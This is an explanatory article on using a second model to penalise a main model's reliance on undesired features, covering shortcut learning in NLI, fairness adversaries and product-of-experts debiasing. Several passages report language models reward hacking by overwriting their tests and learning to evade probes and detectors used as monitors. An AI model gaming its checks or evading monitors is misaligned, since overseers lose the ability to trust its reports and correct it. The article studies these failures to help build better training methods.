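# Using a second model to penalise a model for relying on known undesired features

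## A main model, a side model and a penalty: the general design

An *undesired feature* is a property of the input or of the model's behaviour that helps in training but that developers do not want the model to use, because it may not go with the right answer elsewhere. A *core feature* is a property they do want it to use, such as the meaning of a sentence. Developers sometimes know that their training data contain an undesired feature. One remedy is to build a second model, the *side model*, that captures or detects the feature, and to use it during training to penalise the *main model*, the one they intend to put to use, for relying on that feature. The side model is usually discarded after training.

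Researchers have applied the idea to text classifiers, to systems that answer questions about pictures, to models that predict people's income from census records and, more recently, to large language models. The details differ a good deal, but the underlying problem is the same and comes from the way training works.

### Why training picks up any feature that helps

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Between input and output it computes layers of intermediate numbers, its *internal activations*. A classifier outputs *class probabilities*, for instance 0.8 for "contradiction" and 0.2 for "no contradiction". The *loss* measures how bad that output was, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training computes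 the *gradient*, which gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard aim as the lowest average loss over the training set, which does not measure why an answer was right.

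Suppose a classifier has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. "The shop opens at nine" contradicts "The shop never opens before noon", which contains the negation word "never". It also contradicts "The shop opens at noon", which contains no negation word. The developers have 1,000 labelled training pairs. In 900 of them, a negation word is present if the pair is labelled a contradiction and absent if it isn't. The developers also have a *shifted test set*, in which contradictions no longer tend to contain negation words.

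| Kind of pair | Training set | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation word present | 450 | 250 |
| Contradiction, no negation word | 50 | 250 |
| No contradiction, negation word present | 50 | 250 |
| No contradiction, no negation word | 450 | 250 |
| Pairs on which "negation means contradiction" is right | 900 (90%) | 500 (50%) |

A classifier with a single parameter, *w*, shows how training produces the rule. It gives "contradiction" the probability σ(*w*) when a negation word is present and σ(−*w*) when none is, where σ(*w*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)) turns any number into a probability. At *w* = 0 the classifier answers 50% to everything, and its average loss is 0.693. The gradient there is −0.4, half the difference between the 10% of pairs on which the clue is wrong and the 90% on which it is right. A negative gradient means that a larger *w* lowers the loss, so training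 raises *w* until it reaches about 2.2. The classifier then answers with 90% confidence, and its average loss is 0.325. On the shifted test set its average loss is 1.204, which is worse than answering 50% to everything, because it is confidently wrong on half the pairs.

A real network could also learn to classify by meaning, which would work better on both sets, but networks often learn the worse feature instead. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. It separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the paper's artificial data, a core feature predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut 85% of the time, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks trained on these data relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier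 would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias, while a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In text, a negation word is about as available as a feature can be, and is much easier to extract than whether two sentences can both be true.

The example simplifies a real case. The large datasets for this task, known as natural language inference, came from crowd workers who received one sentence (the premise) and wrote others (the hypotheses) that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' writing habits often revealed the label. Words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicated a contradiction. A simple text classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 67% of one dataset, SNLI,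 correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common of the three labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI* reports that a newer network reached 61.6% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences in a 2025 test on SNLI.

Models that rely on such clues lose accuracy when the clues fail. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, a language network, on a second dataset, MultiNLI, and sorted the test pairs into six groups by label and by whether they contained a negation word. Accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, ran a controlled experiment even closer to the running example. They started each hypothesis with an artificial token that matched the correct label 80% of the time. An ordinary network trained on these data scored 86.5% while the token kept its meaning and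 69.4% when they randomised it. The same network scored 78.9% when the token had been random from the start, so learning from the informative token had lowered its accuracy without the clue by more than nine points.

However, a model may not learn to use every clue in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten surface patterns that were correlated with particular labels in MultiNLI by editing each pattern out of sentences and recording whether the predictions changed. BERT used nine of the patterns. RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same sentence pairs, used six and was unaffected by the patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used.

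Developers could clean the data instead of using a penalty, but this is difficult. They can't just delete negation words, because "not" often decides whether two sentences contradict each other. Deleting the easy pairs can also create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if developers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly with the other two labels and so helps a model predict them.

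### Training by reward

A language model that writes whole answers usually needs another kind of signal, because a question can have many acceptable answers and no single label covers them. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the *policy*, produces an output, a scoring procedure returns a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the best-known version, which starts with a language model that can follow questions, fits a separate reward model to human preferences, and then trains the language model to get high ratings from the reward model.

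A model can earn high reward, just as it can reach a low average loss, while relying on an undesired feature. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave a small language model programming problems to solve in an environment where it could overwrite the function meant to test its code. Overwriting the tests earned reward, and it became common when the model was trained without any countermeasure. The undesired feature here is a property of the model's behaviour, usually called *reward hacking*, whereas in the negation example it was a property of the input.

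Developers often subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, the cost of drifting from a reference model, which is typically the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the policy now gives the output, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. If the reference model split evenly between two answers and the policy now picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, write the quantity to maximise as

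R(y, x) − β · D_KL(π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, R the reward, π the policy, π₀ the reference model and β the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, but some recent training omits it, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). It is also a blunt tool, since it charges for every departure from the reference model, including the improvements that training is supposed to bring.

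### The general objective

A penalty built with a side model is more selective. In its general form, training minimises

L_total(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · P(θ).

Here θ stands for the main model's parameters, L_task is the ordinary loss, and P is a penalty that the developers compute with the side model. P grows with the main model's apparent use of the undesired feature, and the *penalty weight* λ sets how much the penalty counts. In reinforcement learning, training instead maximises the reward minus λ times the penalty, often with the KL term subtracted as well.

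Blunk, Penzel and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Debiasing*, use an objective of this form, but they measure a feature's influence with statistical formulas instead of a side model. Their remarks on λ also apply with a side model. If λ is very small, the task loss dominates and they expect the model to keep using the same features. If λ is very large, training may no longer favour correct predictions at all.

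Invented penalties for the negation example show both failures. One classifier follows the negation rule, one judges by meaning and gets 85% of the pairs right, and one ignores its input and always answers 50%. Their training losses follow from their accuracies if each classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. The penalty is 1 for the negation rule, 0 for the constant answer and 0.2 for the classifier that judges by meaning. The last penalty is above 0 because contradiction and negation go together in the training set, so any accurate classifier's answers will partly track the negation word.

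| Classifier | Task loss | Penalty | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the negation rule | 0.325 | 1 | **0.325** | 0.825 | 2.325 |
| Judges by meaning | 0.423 | 0.2 | 0.423 | **0.523** | 0.823 |
| Always answers 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | **0.693** |

Training favours the classifier with the lowest total, shown in bold. The classifier that judges by meaning has the lowest total only when λ is between about 0.12 and 1.35. The width of this range depends on how cleanly the side model separates the undesired feature from the core feature. If the side model did not separate them at all, it would penalise both classifiers equally, and no value of λ would help.

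Rewards have thresholds of the same kind. Suppose code scores 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, and a detected cheat loses λ. A detected cheat that passes then scores 1 − λ, which is more than an honest failure scores whenever λ is below 1. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of coding models that cheat, reports that a detected shortcut could still outrank an honest failure at λ of 1 or less. After 120 training steps at λ = 1, cheating rates were still 30% to 39% under both penalties the study compared.

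### Three design choices

The objective doesn't specify the side model's input. The side model may get only part of the main model's input, such as a single yes or no for whether a negation word is present in the negation example. Clark and colleagues did this in their artificial-token experiment, where the side model predicted the label from the first token alone. The side model may instead receive the main model's internal activations or output probabilities and try to predict from these whether a negation word was present. When the main model is a policy, the side model can take its finished answer. Wong and colleagues used a large language model to judge finished answers and, as an alternative, a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from internal activations.

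A second choice is how the side model affects the main model. In a *joint prediction*, the developers multiply the two models' class probabilities, rescale them to sum to 1 and compute the loss on the result, a technique called product of experts. If p_j and b_j are the probabilities that the main model and the side model give to class j, the joint loss equals the main model's ordinary loss plus log Σ_j p_j b_j, plus a term that the main model cannot change. The log term acts as the penalty, without a λ. It is largest when the main model puts all its probability on the class to which the side model gives the highest probability. After training, the main model predicts alone.

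The side model can penalise the main model through the *gradient* or through the *reward*. In the first case, training backpropagates the penalty through the side model into the main model, which gives a direction of change for every activation the side model takes in. A penalty on the reward gives much less information, only one number for each finished output. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a training run that uses one frozen probe in both ways. It multiplies the probe's score by a weight α, then adds the result to the loss and subtracts it from the reward.

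A penalty's effect can depend on whether it is added to the reward or directly to the loss. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares the two. Reward penalties kept hacking low in all three training runs with each of two side models. A direct loss penalty with one of the side models kept it low in two runs and failed in the third. When tested afterwards on a fixed set of labelled text, the side models still flagged nearly all the hacking responses after reward training, but flagged no responses at all after training through the loss. A gradient that passes through a detector can train the main model to change what the detector picks up without changing its behaviour. Three runs per condition are few, though, and Wong and colleagues saw policies learn to evade a probe that acted only through the reward.

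The remaining choice is whether to freeze the side model or train it alongside the main model. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, froze their side models while the main model trained. These had 4 million parameters, against the main model's 110 million. A frozen side model takes little compute and is stable, but it cannot adapt if the main model starts to encode the feature in a new way. Training the side model throughout lets it adapt, but the two models then train against each other. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), who use this arrangement in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, concede that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory and in practice.

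In principle the choices combine freely. In practice most methods fall into one of three forms.

| Form of the method | Input to the side model | Route to the main model | Frozen or trained alongside | In the negation example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-only model | Part of the input, or features computed from it | Joint prediction | Usually frozen | Predicts "contradiction" from the negation word alone |
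| Adversary | The main model's output probabilities or internal activations | Gradient | Trained alongside | Tries to tell from the main model whether a negation word was present |
| Detector | Finished outputs, or activations recorded while the model produces them | Reward | Usually frozen | Flags a written verdict that rests on the negation word |

### Where the idea came from

Two lines of research began using side models for different reasons. In fairness research, the undesired feature was typically a protected attribute, such as a person's gender or ethnicity. Leaving it out of the data was not enough, because the model could infer it from other variables. A postcode, for example, may be a good predictor of ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a side model, called an adversary, to predict the protected attribute from the main model's output, and trained the main model to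 make those predictions fail. They took the idea of training two networks against each other from earlier work on generating realistic images.

Research on dataset bias began with suspiciously high test scores, like those of the classifier that never received the premise. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) later argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, which they called shortcut learning. Clark and colleagues distinguished their problem from the one in fairness research. A model that judges contradictions has to use the word "not" without treating it as enough to decide the answer, whereas a model that predicts income can ignore a person's gender altogether. They let a bias-only model account for the easy pattern, so that the main model had less to gain from learning it.

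Later work applied the idea to the behaviour of language models. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) used a probe to find markers of sycophancy, the habit of putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy, inside a reward model, and lowered the reward accordingly. Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on a language model's activations and used it to influence which answers the training favoured. These features are harder to define than a negation word, and the main model can produce new versions of them while it trains.

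## What it means to rely on a feature

Penalising a model for relying on a feature requires a way to measure reliance, which can mean several things. Suppose developers want to know whether a classifier relies on negation words when it judges whether two sentences contradict each other. They could check whether the network's internal activations reveal the presence of a negation word. They could compare the classifier's answers on sentence pairs with and without one, either across all pairs or only among those with the same true label. They could also edit the word and see whether the answer changes. These tests can give different results for the same model. In the table, Z is the undesired feature, Y the true label and Ŷ the main model's output.

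| Meaning | The model relies on Z if | Test in the negation example |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | a probe predicts Z from the internal activations better than guessing would | Train a probe to tell whether the pair contained a negation word |
| Dependence | the distribution of Ŷ differs between values of Z | Compare the answers on pairs with and without a negation word |
| Dependence given the label | the distribution of Ŷ differs between values of Z among examples with the same Y | Make that comparison among contradictions only, then among the other pairs |
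| Direct use | changing Z, and nothing else in the input, changes Ŷ | Replace the negation word and run the model again |

### Dependence, with and without the true label

Fairness researchers have names for the absence of each of the two kinds of dependence. *Demographic parity* holds when Ŷ and Z are independent, and *equality of odds* holds when they are independent given Y. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the second condition as "equalized odds". For a yes-or-no label, it means that the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same for both values of Z.

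The formal definition in the paper by Zhang and colleagues misprints this condition. It requires Ŷ and Z to be independent given Ŷ, which every model satisfies because nothing about Ŷ is uncertain once Ŷ is known. The condition should read "given Y", as it does in the paper's later proposition on the subject.

The negation example shows how much the two conditions differ. In the training set, 90% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 10% of the pairs without one. The table gives the share of pairs that each classifier labels "contradiction", with and without a negation word. The figures for the classifier that judges by meaning are based on the assumption that its mistakes are equally common in every kind of pair.

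| Classifier | All pairs | True contradictions | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the negation rule | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Judges by meaning, 85% right | 78% / 22% | 85% / 85% | 15% / 15% |
| Always right | 90% / 10% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Even the classifier that is always right violates demographic parity, by 80 percentage points. It satisfies equality of odds, and so does the classifier that judges by meaning. A main argument Hardt and colleagues made for equality of odds was that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever the label is correlated with the feature. They also noted that a model can satisfy demographic parity while selecting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages selected match.

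Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, proved a similar point for image classifiers. In their example, the training photographs show mostly dogs with bright fur and cats with dark fur. They assume that a signal S, such as the animal's shape, determines the label L, and that fur colour B depends partly on S because of how the photographs were chosen. In the linear case, L = ζS and B = αS + noise. The optimal classifier recovers S and outputs ζS. The covariance of that output with B is ζα·Var(S), which is nonzero whenever the data are biased, so the output is statistically dependent on fur colour although the classifier never uses it. The dependence disappears once the label is given, because the output equals the label and so cannot vary. The proof requires that the feature has no effect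 on the label. Reimers and colleagues note that this does not hold for a system that predicts absence from work, where sex can affect the true answer through pregnancy.

### A model that is independent of a feature and still uses it

Plain independence is therefore too strict a test in one respect. A classifier can also pass it and still use the feature, as a toy example in the paper by Zhang and colleagues shows, although Reimers and colleagues write that independence "obviously ensures" that it does not.

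The undesired feature r is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity v equals r plus noise. The model receives r and u, where u is v plus further noise, and has to predict whether w, another noisy copy of v, is above zero. All the noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. For example, r could be membership of a group, v a skill, u a test score and w later performance.

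Ordinary training gave a *logit*, the number that σ turns into a probability, of about 0.7u + 0.7r. Equal weights make sense because the best estimate of v from the two inputs is their average. Zhang and colleagues added an adversary that tried to predict r from the model's output. The penalised model's logit was about 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6.

To see why the adversary can no longer succeed, write the noise in v as e₁ and the further noise in u as e₂. Then v = r + e₁ and u = r + e₁ + e₂, so

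u − r = e₁ + e₂.

Neither noise term depends on r, so their sum has mean 0 and variance 2 whether r is 0 or 1. The penalised logit is 0.6(u − r) + 0.6, so it has the same distribution in both groups, with mean 0.6 and variance 0.72. The output therefore meets demographic parity exactly.

If u stays at 1 and r changes from 0 to 1, the penalised logit falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and the predicted probability falls from 77% to 65%. The model uses r to cancel the information about r that comes in through u. The last model in the table, added for comparison, leaves r out.

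| Model | Logit | Average logit, r = 0 | Average logit, r = 1 | Change when r goes from 0 to 1 and u stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7u + 0.7r | 0 | 1.4 | +0.7 |
| Penalised | 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Leaves r out | 0.7u | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The penalised model uses r directly nearly as much as the ordinary one does, but in the opposite direction. The model that leaves r out doesn't use it directly, but its output still depends on r because u depends on r. The penalised model's direct use of r cancels r's effect through u only while r affects u as it did in training. If r stopped raising u, the penalised model's average logit would be 0.6 in one group and 0 in the other.

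The penalised model also fails equality of odds. Among examples whose true label is positive, its average logit is 0.94 when r = 0 and 0.77 when r = 1. An example with r = 0 needed more favourable noise to become positive, and part of that noise also appears in u − r.

Equality of odds also has a counterexample. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations in which a lender scores applicants. In the first, repayment differs between two groups, and the best score adds group membership to a measure of the applicant's financial activity. In the second, income alone determines the chance of repayment, so the best score is income. They chose the numbers so that group, repayment and best score have the same joint distribution in both situations. The best score therefore fails equality of odds in both, even though it doesn't use the group in the second. The best score that satisfies equality of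 odds in the second situation is income minus a term for the group, so it passes by using the group. No test based only on outputs, labels and the feature can distinguish the two situations.

Withholding the feature from the model doesn't prevent this sort of compensation. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) simulated hiring based only on work experience, with women averaging 5 years and men 11. They trained a classifier to hire men and women at similar rates without seeing an applicant's sex. It came close to parity by giving weight to hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained classifier would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom the unconstrained classifier would have rejected.

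### Information that the model holds but does not use

Decodability is the easiest of the four meanings to measure, since it requires only a probe and some labelled examples. A high probe score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that anything later in the network uses it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing information from BERT. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from the representations BERT uses to predict words, then projected out the directions the probe used. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common value. If word prediction got worse, the model had been using the property. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

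| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the most common value) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read all three properties well, but removing the phrase boundaries did not harm word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. These results are for words that BERT could see. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than random removal, so calling the boundaries "unused" is slightly too strong there. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find,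 and an earlier layer may already have used the boundaries.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks that either did or did not require a property such as tense or the number of the subject. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. A penalty on decodability can therefore fall on information that has no effect on the model's answers. A layer that carries no trace of a feature can't pass it on, but a failed probe doesn't prove that there is no trace, because a stronger probe might find one.

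### Features that the task sometimes needs

The ideal described so far, a model that doesn't use the undesired feature at all, suits fur colour but, as Clark and colleagues noted, not negation words. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate the two cases using two probabilities from the theory of causation. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example's label would change if something else replaced the feature. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

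In the pair "The shop opens at nine" and "The shop never opens before noon", replacing "never" with "always" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary here. It is far from sufficient, because adding "never" to a random sentence usually doesn't create a contradiction. A director's name in a film review is normally neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive verdict. Joshi and colleagues treat both features as spurious because neither is sufficient, but only the director's name is irrelevant. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency both depend on the context, and estimating them requires people to label the edited examples.

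Several of the tests above give the wrong result when a feature is necessary, as a negation word can be. Developers want the model to use the word directly, since changing it often should change the answer. They are looking for a model that relies on the word alone. To detect this, they have to keep the word and vary the rest of the sentence, which introduces new difficulties that can distort the result. Joshi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with another feature, high word overlap between the two sentences, which tends to go with the label "entailment" (the hypothesis follows from the premise). On high-overlap pairs without entailment, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% when the pairs came from MultiNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS sentences also require understanding passives and other constructions that are rare in MultiNLI,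 so part of the gap may have nothing to do with overlap.

Whether a feature can be decoded is a misleading guide to reliance here too. Joshi and colleagues used Elazar and colleagues' projection technique to remove word overlap from RoBERTa's representations, and accuracy on the pairs most affected fell sharply. Removing an irrelevant clue, a "!!" that they had attached mostly to neutral pairs, made little difference. They also trained networks with three methods meant to reduce reliance, one of them a product of experts with a bias-only model. Probes could still detect word overlap with 88% to 92% accuracy, against 90.5% after ordinary training. A network has to represent overlap or negation to process how it combines with the rest of a sentence. Of the three methods, only discarding training examples until the "!!" was unrelated to the label made it much harder to extract.

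Joshi and colleagues isolated the cause with a small artificial task. The input was a string of ten integers, and the label depended on whether the first two matched. In one version the presence of the number 2 was irrelevant, and in the other it reversed the label. As they weakened the correlation between the number 2 and the label, the presence of a 2 became harder to read from the network in the first version but stayed easy to read in the second, even at zero correlation.

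### Counterfactual invariance and the direction of cause

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, set out to connect what happens when a feature changes with what developers can measure in ordinary data. They write X(z) for the input that would have occurred if the feature had had the value z and all else had been equal. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

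f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

with exceptions of probability zero at most.

Counterfactual invariance resembles the absence of direct use, except that X(z) includes every change the feature would have caused elsewhere in the input. In the toy example, setting r to 1 also raises u by 1, because r affects v and v affects u. The penalised logit, 0.6(u − r) + 0.6, stays the same, so the penalised model is counterfactually invariant to r, even though its logit changes by 0.6 when r changes and u does not. The model treats two people from different groups with the same test score differently, but it makes the same prediction for a person as it would have made had that person belonged to the other group. Which result matters depends on what the developers care about.

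Nobody observes both X(z) and X(z′) for the same example, so developers can't check counterfactual invariance in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues derived a pattern of independence that every invariant model must show. The pattern depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

When readers vote on whether a product review was helpful, the input causes the label, because they vote after reading the text. Suppose the undesired feature is the review's sentiment. It may correlate with helpfulness only because people who review books are more cheerful and people who read book reviews vote more generously. An invariant model uses only what sentiment doesn't affect, such as the topic. If topic and sentiment are unrelated, the model's output is independent of sentiment, so demographic parity is the condition to impose. Equality of odds would be wrong here because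 looking only at reviews with the same label creates a link between topic and sentiment. Among reviews with many votes, for example, those on a dull topic probably got their votes for another reason, such as being about books, and book reviews are more cheerful.

MultiNLI workers were given the label before they wrote, and the instruction to write a contradiction affected both what their sentences meant and whether they used negation words. A model that uses only the meaning will therefore give answers that correlate with negation, because the label affects both. This correlation disappears among examples with the same label, so the appropriate condition is equality of odds. The same condition applies when the input causes the label but the unwanted correlation comes from how examples were selected, provided the correlation is purely spurious.

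Veitch and colleagues tested this by penalising a statistical distance between the output distributions for different values of the feature. They did not use a second model, though they note that an adversary could serve the same purpose. On MultiNLI, the penalty that compared outputs within each label clearly raised accuracy in the worst group of pairs and slightly lowered overall accuracy. The penalty that ignored the label did not improve on ordinary training. In an experiment with product reviews where the label influenced the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than training with no penalty did.

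The independence conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. They apply to whole distributions, whereas invariance applies to each example. A common cause missing from the causal diagram can also hide an effect of the feature.

Joshi and colleagues' deeper objection is that counterfactual invariance is the wrong goal for a necessary feature. They agree that workers' habits tie negation to the label, but they add a causal arrow from the word to the label, since changing "not" can change the correct label, and the model's prediction should then change too. Veitch and colleagues partly concede this, noting that an invariant model ignores any part of the input that the feature affects, even if that part would help on every dataset. Their improvement on MultiNLI suggests that penalising violations of the matching independence condition can still be useful where full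 invariance would be a mistake.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts counterfactual invariance with the proposal that no single input feature should carry any information about the label by itself. According to Joshi and colleagues, neither condition implies the other, and neither is right for a necessary feature.

### Penalties that measure use directly

If developers can point to the feature in the input, they can penalise its use without using an independence criterion. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, marked the parts of each input that should not matter and penalised the squared gradient of the model's log probabilities with respect to those parts. A small gradient means that a slight change there would hardly affect the output. They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner, whose shade revealed the digit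 in training but was random in the test. A network trained without the penalty reached 55% test accuracy, while the penalised network reached 96%, the same as that architecture achieved on digits without patches. However, the gradient only describes small changes, and far from the boundary between two classes it can be close to zero even if a larger change would alter the answer.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, made the whole change instead. Their baseline classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. During training they replaced each identity word with another at random and added

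λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|

to the loss, where g is the logit, x the original comment and x′ the edited one. This is the test of direct use turned into a penalty. On non-toxic comments, the average change in predicted probability after a swap fell from 0.140 to 0.002 at λ = 5. For identity words that the training had not swapped, it fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. The penalty removed the use of particular words, and little of that carried over to the rest of the category.

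The same experiment shows that direct use and dependence given the label can diverge in real data. The average difference in true positive rates between identity groups grew from 0.082 to 0.112, while the average difference in true negative rates shrank from 0.084 to 0.041. Some identity words were necessary features. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, and a model trained to treat the two alike will miss the insult. Of 83 toxic comments that the baseline caught and the penalised model missed, Garg and colleagues judged that 27 were of this kind.

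Blunk and colleagues penalise the measured influence of each undesired feature, and they tried two kinds of measure. *Contextual decomposition* splits the output into a contribution from the chosen inputs and a contribution from everything else, in a single pass through the network. It measures direct use, but only works for a feature that consists of particular inputs. The other kind, taken from Reimers and colleagues, estimates how strongly the output depends on the feature given the true label. It can handle a feature spread over the whole input. Although it is called "influence", it measures only this dependence, so the lending example applies to it.

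Blunk and colleagues used one such measure to raise test accuracy from 58% to 70% on coloured digits whose colour predicted the label in training but not in the test. Random errors in the labels limited a model that used only shape to 75% accuracy. The outcome was very sensitive to λ. On a simple regression problem, penalising three of nine inputs through contextual decomposition gave an average squared error of 0.002 at λ = 1 and 0.66 at λ = 10,000.

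### What each form of side model measures

A bias-only model doesn't measure any of the four quantities. Training on the joint prediction penalises the main model for agreeing with the bias-only model, but the main model must also help fit the true label, so the result can come close to equality of odds. If the rest of the evidence is independent of the feature given the label, then so is the output of the main model with the lowest joint loss.

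An adversary measures decodability if it reads the model's internal activations, and dependence if it reads the output probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give the adversary the true label along with the output probabilities, so it measures dependence given the label. A weak adversary underestimates any of these quantities because it detects only what it can learn.

In reinforcement learning, the undesired feature is usually a behaviour, and the prompt contains no corresponding word to edit. A detector run on finished outputs checks whether the behaviour is present, which is a more direct question than any of the four questions above. A probe used as a detector measures decodability, and it may respond to information that the policy represents but doesn't act on, as BERT did with phrase boundaries. Measuring direct use requires changing the feature and recording what happens to the output,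 which bias-only models, adversaries and detectors don't do.

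## Side models that make the biased prediction themselves

A bias-only model predicts the label from the undesired feature alone, so the main model gains little from learning the same pattern. Clark and colleagues trained networks this way in 2019, and since 2023 researchers have applied the idea to reward models that give high scores to long answers.

### Training on the product

The training has two stages. Clark and colleagues first train the bias-only model on the ordinary training set. In the negation example, it would learn that a negation word means a 90% chance of contradiction. They then freeze this model and train the main model, which reads the whole input. Training computes the loss on the rescaled product of the main model's probabilities p_j and the bias-only model's probabilities b_j:

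p̂_j = p_j b_j / Σ_k p_k b_k.

The gradient changes only the main model's parameters, and the developers keep only that model after training.

A three-class example shows how the product changes the gradient. The main model computes a logit for each class and turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a class's logit is p̂_j − 1 for the right class and p̂_j for the other two, where p̂_j is the product's probability for class j. A negative gradient means that training raises the logit. Suppose that the bias-only model always gives 0.9 to the class that the feature indicates and 0.05 to each of the others, and that the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each class 1/3. The product then equals the bias-only model's probabilities.

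| Training example | Gradient on the right class's logit | Gradient on the indicated class's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature indicates the right class, no side model | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Feature indicates a wrong class, no side model | −0.67 | +0.33 |
| Feature indicates the right class, with side model | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Feature indicates a wrong class, with side model | −0.95 | +0.90 |

With the side model, an example on which the feature fails pushes the right class's logit 9.5 times as hard as one on which it works. The last column shows why the main model stops learning the feature. If the feature indicates the right class 90% of the time, the average gradient on the indicated class without a side model is 0.9 × (−0.67) + 0.1 × 0.33, or about −0.57, so the main model learns to follow the feature. With the side model, the average is 0.9 × (−0.10) + 0.1 × 0.90, which is zero.

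The small gradient on easy examples also reduces what the main model can learn from them about core features. Clark and colleagues concede that the method in effect shrinks the training set.

### The assumption behind the product

Multiplying the probabilities is not an arbitrary choice. Let Z be the undesired feature, S everything else in the input and Y the label. Bayes' rule gives

P(Y | S, Z) ∝ P(Y | S) · P(Z | Y, S).

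If Z and S are independent given the label, the last factor is just P(Z | Y), and a second use of Bayes' rule gives

P(Y | S, Z) ∝ P(Y | S) · P(Y | Z) / P(Y).

The bias-only model supplies P(Y | Z). When all classes are equally common, P(Y) is constant and can be ignored. If the product then fits the data perfectly, the main model must supply P(Y | S), the prediction from everything except the feature. Developers usually can't train a model for P(Y | S) directly, because they have no version of the input without the feature.

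Clark and colleagues leave out P(Y) even when some classes are more common than others. In their experiments on answering questions about pictures, they wanted the main model to lose its preference for common answers anyway.

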